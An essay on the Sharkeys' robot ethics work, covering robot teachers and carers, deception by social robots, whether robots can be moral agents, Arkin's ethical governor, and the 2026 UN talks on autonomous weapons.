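In *Should we welcome robot teachers?* (2016), Amanda considered four roles for a classroom robot: a teacher, a companion for the pupils, a companion that the pupils look after, and a telepresence robot that lets a human teacher work from a distance. She saw good reasons not to welcome full robot teachers and gave both kinds of companion "a cautious welcome at best". Children might become attached to them, and a robot that passes as a friend can also record how they respond. A robot in charge of a class would also have to control children's behaviour, which means deciding what counts as bad behaviour.

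She accepted robots that offer educational experiences children could not otherwise have. EdSurge (2017) reported one of her examples, a robot used to teach English in Korea, with which pupils were willing to share their mistakes. But limiting robots to experiences that are otherwise unavailable is a weak safeguard, because a great many things are unavailable in a school that can't afford enough teachers. The Sharkeys had objected to the same kind of argument for robot nannies.

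She went further in *Robot teachers: the very idea!*, a response to a theory of teaching in humans and other animals. There she argued that robots can't teach in any meaningful sense and should be no more than educational tools.

### Deception

Many of these worries involve deception, and a common reply is that nobody meant to deceive anyone. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. Paro can comfort people without anyone trying to convince them that it is a real seal. In 2021 Amanda and Noel answered that deception depends on what the person comes to believe, so someone who thinks a robot loves them is deceived, whatever its makers intended.

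They gave examples from nature and from dementia care. The viceroy butterfly is edible, but it deceives birds without intending to, because it looks like the monarch, which they avoid. Some people with dementia believe a toy doll is a real baby, and will even give up their bed to it, although its makers designed it for children.

The viceroy's markings evolved because they fool birds, but nobody gave the doll its features to fool adults. The doll is deceptive only if every object that gives someone a false belief deceives them, and by that definition a straight stick that looks bent in water is deceptive too. Social robots are more like the viceroy because, as Nyholm and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social Robots and Society*, their designers deliberately draw on people's tendency to treat machines as human. One can therefore call the result deception without showing that anyone lied or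 accepting such a broad definition.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, disagrees about which robots deserve the criticism. He is more worried about robots that hide abilities they have, for example by turning their eyes away while still recording, than about robots that display feelings they lack. He doesn't think "deception" is the best word for displaying such feelings. The Sharkeys share his worry about hidden abilities, since a child may confide in a robot friend without realising who else will hear.

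The Sharkeys don't think all deception is wrong. In 2010 they judged an illusion by its intended use and its consequences, but by 2021 they judged it only by its likely harm. Someone who believes a robot cares about them may neglect other people, and their relatives may visit less if they believe it too. People may also overestimate what a robot understands. The Sharkeys doubted, for instance, that a robot minder could distinguish a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster.

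In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares such illusions to a magic show, which the magician and the audience create together. The Sharkeys accepted this for audiences who know they are watching a trick, but thought it much less likely to be true of young children or older people with cognitive problems.

They ruled out holding the robot responsible, because it does only what people have programmed or trained it to do. Users may play a part, but they can hardly help responding to a machine that seems to need them. Developers and sellers share responsibility for harm they should have foreseen, especially if they advertise a toy as having "real emotions".

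The Sharkeys doubted that regular reminders that a robot is only a machine would stop people becoming attached to it. They preferred to put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as with medicines. Robots for the care of children or vulnerable older people would be illegal unless there was convincing evidence that they improve wellbeing. Paro might meet this standard, since the Sharkeys cite a randomised trial as evidence of its benefits. A full-time robot nanny for babies would remain illegal, because the evidence would have to come from an experiment that the Sharkeys consider unethical.

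## Should robots make moral decisions, or decisions to kill?

A robot nanny has to judge when to stop a child from doing something, and a robot teacher has to judge when to punish one. In 2017 Amanda published two papers on whether machines could make such decisions. She thought they couldn't yet and probably wouldn't soon, so people should keep them out of jobs that call for moral judgement. She then turned to the most extreme of these jobs, deciding whom to kill.

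### Why robots aren't responsible

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017), Amanda commented on the principle that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research funder. She agreed with the principle but pointed out that it came without reasons, and offered two.

The first is biological. Mammals look after their own bodies and avoid pain. According to the philosopher Patricia Churchland, brain chemicals such as oxytocin extend this concern to close relatives, so that a mother is anxious when her young are in danger. More complex social feelings, including pain at being left out or disapproved of, build on this, and animals come to adopt their group's practices as their own. Amanda saw signs of a sense of justice in other mammals too. Capuchin monkeys working for treats refused to carry on when they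 saw another monkey get a better treat for the same work.

A robot lacks even the first step, because it doesn't care what happens to its own body. If someone removes one of its wheels, it feels no pain. Programmers can make it behave as if it cared about the wheel, or about a person, but it would only be following their instructions.

The second reason is that robots depend on their designers. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller compare a person who opens a door for someone carrying a package with a door that opens automatically. Only the person deserves any credit. Amanda thought the same was true of robots that learn, since people choose their training and decide to deploy them.

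This second argument is a good reason not to let people blame their machines, but it doesn't show that a machine could never share the responsibility. Parents and teachers shape children, who are still responsible for what they do as adults. The case against robots as moral agents therefore rests mainly on biology, and Churchland's account explains how mammals came to care about others, not whether anything else could. Amanda admitted that it was difficult to rule out a robot that people had trained or raised to be moral, but she saw no sign of one.

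### The robot that dithered

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Amanda examined robots that people had already built. Alan Winfield and colleagues had made one that tries to reach a goal without falling into a "hole", a danger area on the floor. Other robots, standing in for people, move around the same floor. The first robot simulates its possible moves, predicts how each would affect itself and the others, and chooses one using preferences set by its programmers. If a stand-in is heading for the hole, the robot can block its path.

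When two stand-ins headed for the hole at once, the robot sometimes dithered between them because it had no way to decide which to save first. Winfield's team called the robot "minimally ethical". Amanda thought it was really a safety system. In her view, moral competence is needed in situations that are ambiguous, depend on social context and have no single correct answer.

By that standard, blocking one stand-in is a matter of safety, but choosing between two, which is where the robot got stuck, looks like a moral problem. In a later experiment, Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst programmed one robot to warn a stand-in that it was going the wrong way, and another to send it the wrong way. They concluded that a robot that can be ethical can equally well be unethical.

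Amanda found the same narrowness in other systems, each of which handled one kind of situation. Susan and Michael Anderson used examples to teach a system when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. They also built a version for a small humanoid robot that decides whether to remind patients to take their medicine. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison used stories to teach a simulated character to obtain medicine without stealing it.

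### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ron Arkin was more ambitious, writing that military robots could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can take risks that a soldier wouldn't. It may have better sensors, combine information faster, and be less prone to see what it expects. It has no emotions to cloud its judgement, and it could report abuses by the people fighting alongside it.

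Arkin's "ethical governor" is a program that checks each action before a weapon carries it out. It blocks any action that breaks its stored version of the laws of war or that the mission's rules of engagement don't call for. It then compares the expected harm to civilians with a table of how much is acceptable for a target of that military importance. In simulated tests, it limited civilian harm as intended.

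Andreas Matthias objected that many of the rules are too vague for a program to follow. The rules of engagement for Kosovo, for example, allowed soldiers to open fire on someone "about to commit an act which endangers life" if there was no other way to prevent it. Applying this rule means working out what someone intends. Commanders can also override the governor, so Matthias thought it was really an adviser. Unlike a soldier, it can't refuse an immoral order.

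The table is also a problem because people have already answered the hardest moral question in the procedure, how many civilian deaths a target is worth, before the program runs. Noel has made a similar distinction between an "easy" version of the problem, which is the only one Arkin's governor deals with, and a "hard" one. In the easy version, a robot chooses the weapon that would kill the fewest children near a school. In the hard version, someone has to decide whether the military advantage justifies any attack near the school.

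### Limiting robots or improving them

Amanda saw some value in continued attempts to build ethical robots, but she thought it was more responsible to keep robots out of situations that require moral competence. Besides war, she was concerned about policing, teaching and the care of children and older people. Even a robot bartender would have to decide whom to stop serving.

She also wanted researchers to stop calling their machines "ethical" or "humane", because such words could encourage people to trust machines with decisions they can't handle and to forget who is responsible.

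Wendell Wallach, who favours building moral machines, argued that engineers would discover the machines' limits by testing them. Amanda replied that developers are keener to show what a system can do than what it can't, and that nobody needs to leave children with a robot for long periods to find out that it is a bad carer. She did accept James Moor's argument that trying to teach ethics to machines would improve people's understanding of ethics.

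The debate continued after her papers. Poulsen, Anderson and colleagues (2019), including Winfield and both Andersons, defended such work in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that robots will inevitably need moral skills as they become more involved in social life, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly.

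If societies can't keep robots out of situations that call for moral decisions, a robot with limited moral skills is probably better than one with none. Self-driving cars are a hard case for Amanda. She mentions early on that they may face life-or-death choices, but leaves them out of her later discussion of where to restrict robots. If they crashed less often than human drivers, restricting them would lead to more deaths.

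### Biology or emotions?

The philosopher John Danaher thinks the biology in Amanda's argument is "a bit of a red herring", and that emotions do the real work. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, sets out her reasoning roughly like this:

1. An explicit moral agent, one that can represent ethical principles and act on them, needs emotions about other people, such as empathy, shame and resentment.
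2. Only something made of living material can have these emotions.
3. Robots can't be made of living material.
4. Robots therefore can't be explicit moral agents.

Danaher doubts the second and third steps. He argues that living creatures are extremely complicated biochemical machines, and that biologists no longer believe a special force separates them from everything else. He therefore questions why only living things should have emotions.

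The emphasis on emotions fits what Amanda wrote. She discusses Jesse Prinz's argument that people can make moral judgements without empathy, but not without emotions such as anger. The conclusion is stronger than hers, though. She thinks robots are unlikely to understand human social situations in the near future, which she calls "a statement that cannot be proved". To support this, she doesn't have to show that there is an unbridgeable gap between living things and machines, only that nobody has built a robot with emotions or knows how to. That could change as technology develops.

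### Language models and moral answers

Amanda compared the systems of 2017 with Bertram Malle's list of what moral competence requires: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thinking and feeling, moral decision-making, and the ability to explain moral judgements to others. She found that none of them came close to meeting it. Malle had suggested that robots could learn norms from novels, conversations and films, with people giving feedback on their conclusions.

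Developers now train language models in a broadly similar way, first on huge amounts of text and then with feedback on their answers. These models can discuss a wide range of moral problems and give reasons for their conclusions, so machines are no longer limited to one narrow moral scenario each.

However, a model isn't morally responsible just because it gives good answers. The Andersons themselves distinguished doing the right thing from being morally responsible for it, which they thought required intentions and free will. On Johnson and Miller's view, a model deserves no more moral credit than the automatic door, even if its advice is excellent.

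Good answers to written questions do not show that a robot would act well. Amanda distinguished robots that must interpret a social situation as it happens from systems that people supply with information. Someone who types a moral problem into a language model has already noticed the problem and decided which details matter. A robot in a playground would have to detect, without being told, that a game had turned into bullying.

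### Three arguments against autonomous weapons

Amanda supports a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, published online in 2018, she sorted the arguments for a ban into three groups.

Some objections to autonomous weapons concern what the weapons can do. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and attack only when military necessity justifies it. Noel argued that robots can't reliably recognise civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered, and that nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could use. Robots also don't understand what is going on around them, whereas a person might realise that a group of insurgents is burying its dead, or that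 someone has forced children to carry rifles.

Other arguments, including the appeal to dignity, concern what weapons should be allowed to do, however well those weapons perform. Peter Asaro holds that the laws of war presuppose human judgement, because someone has to interpret them. Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that killing without human deliberation is arbitrary and leaves nobody accountable for mistakes.

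The third group is about consequences. Leaders may be quicker to start wars that don't risk their own soldiers' lives. Fighting could speed up, and the software controlling opposing weapons could interact in ways nobody predicted. Guglielmo Tamburrini warns that swarms of autonomous weapons might destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would make striking first more tempting.

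### Do these weapons offend human dignity?

Heyns and several campaigners say that letting a machine decide to kill someone is an affront to dignity, because the machine can't understand the value of a life. The target becomes an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity. Heyns thought that the side using the weapon also loses dignity, since its people give up the chance to make a moral decision.

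Dieter Birnbacher objects that campaigners use "dignity" too loosely, sometimes to mean the whole of morality or just to express disgust. He argues that dignity belongs to individuals, not to the human species, and that it implies a short list of basic rights, such as not being severely humiliated or used merely as a means. Autonomous weapons can violate these rights by making civilians live in dread, but so can drones with human pilots. Amanda replied that each decision to let a machine kill might offend the dignity of the individual killed, so the argument doesn't have to be about the species.

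Ariadna Pop complains that campaigners don't explain how being killed by a machine offends human dignity. If dignity comes from people's ability to direct their own lives, as Kant thought, then any force that interferes with this ability offends dignity. If dignity is a kind of high rank that everyone now shares, one could argue that it is degrading to be killed by a lesser thing such as a machine, but Pop notes that campaigners don't argue this. She thinks they should stop using the word "dignity".

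Amanda didn't go that far. She organised her own view around four questions.

| Question | Amanda's answer |
|---|---|
| How do autonomous weapons threaten dignity? | They can't value the lives they take, they replace human reflection, and they cause fear and suffering |
| Does it help the campaign to say so? | Probably, since people react strongly even without a clear definition |
| Do they offend dignity in a way that other weapons don't? | They aren't unique: other weapons and technologies offend it too |
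| How important is the dignity argument? | It is one reason among many, and not the most compelling |

On the first question, she added that the weapons would reduce people's access to at least four of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. The second and fourth answers lead to different conclusions, as one of her examples shows. When scientists called for a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The promise sounds good, but Amanda couldn't tell what else it ruled out. It might have covered all military research or only weapons that break the laws of war.

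### Which argument is best?

Amanda finds the arguments about ability most convincing. She says autonomous weapons can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, because no set of rules will always separate the two and because the weapons don't understand human actions and intentions.

Her earlier work suggests a problem with the point about rules. In 1997 she and Noel recommended neural nets for tasks where nobody can write down exact rules, and a trained net doesn't need a definition of a civilian. But they also said that a net's test results mean little unless the test examples are representative. An enemy has good reason to create situations the designers didn't test. Copies of the same net would also make the same mistakes on the same inputs, so one flaw could affect a whole fleet.

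Arkin claims that robots could make fewer mistakes than soldiers, not that they would be perfect. Testing this would require comparing the errors of soldiers and weapons in realistic conditions. Neither simulations of the governor nor examples of things a robot would misunderstand provide that comparison.

If weapons became more accurate than soldiers, the argument from ability would weaken, and might even favour using them. Amanda answers that a weapon could follow the laws of war only if it were a moral agent with real concern for people, which she doubts will ever be possible. This ties her case for a ban to the claim about emotions that Danaher questions. Her answer also seems too strong for some of the law, since a machine might learn to recognise a surrender without caring about the person surrendering. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is much harder to learn, because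 people don't agree on the right answers.

The argument from human judgement doesn't depend on machines staying bad at the job, but if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, its supporters would have to accept extra deaths so that a person made each decision. Heyns's point about accountability is also hard to reconcile with Amanda's 2017 papers, in which the people who deploy a robot always remain responsible for what it does. It could still be difficult in practice to establish which of them to punish.

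Better weapons would make some worries about consequences more serious, because a war with few losses on one's own side is easier to start. This is a good reason to follow Amanda's broader advice to use all three kinds of argument. She suggests that politicians may care most about global stability, lawyers and philosophers about human judgement, and AI researchers about what the technology can do.

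### The UN talks in 2026

When Amanda wrote, 26 states supported a ban. By November 2026, about 100 wanted legally binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Such rules need not ban the weapons completely. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision.

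In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. More than 70 states now accept the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

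The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. During the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Most states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At around 2 a.m. the draft still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 that phrase was gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", a word Russia refused to accept.

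The states therefore have two years to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it watered down. Løvold thinks states that want real rules will have to make them elsewhere. There is plenty of support outside the convention, judging by Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That vote was in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

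States also haven't settled what any agreement would contain. The president told AFP, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the next stage should establish which weapons existing law forbids and which it merely allows states to regulate. Løvold reports that one draft from the week would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That would exclude weapons that can't follow the laws of war, which is the case Amanda finds most convincing, but it could leave room for any that can. Asaro thinks existing law already implies that a human must make the decision to kill, but wants states to make this an explicit rule.
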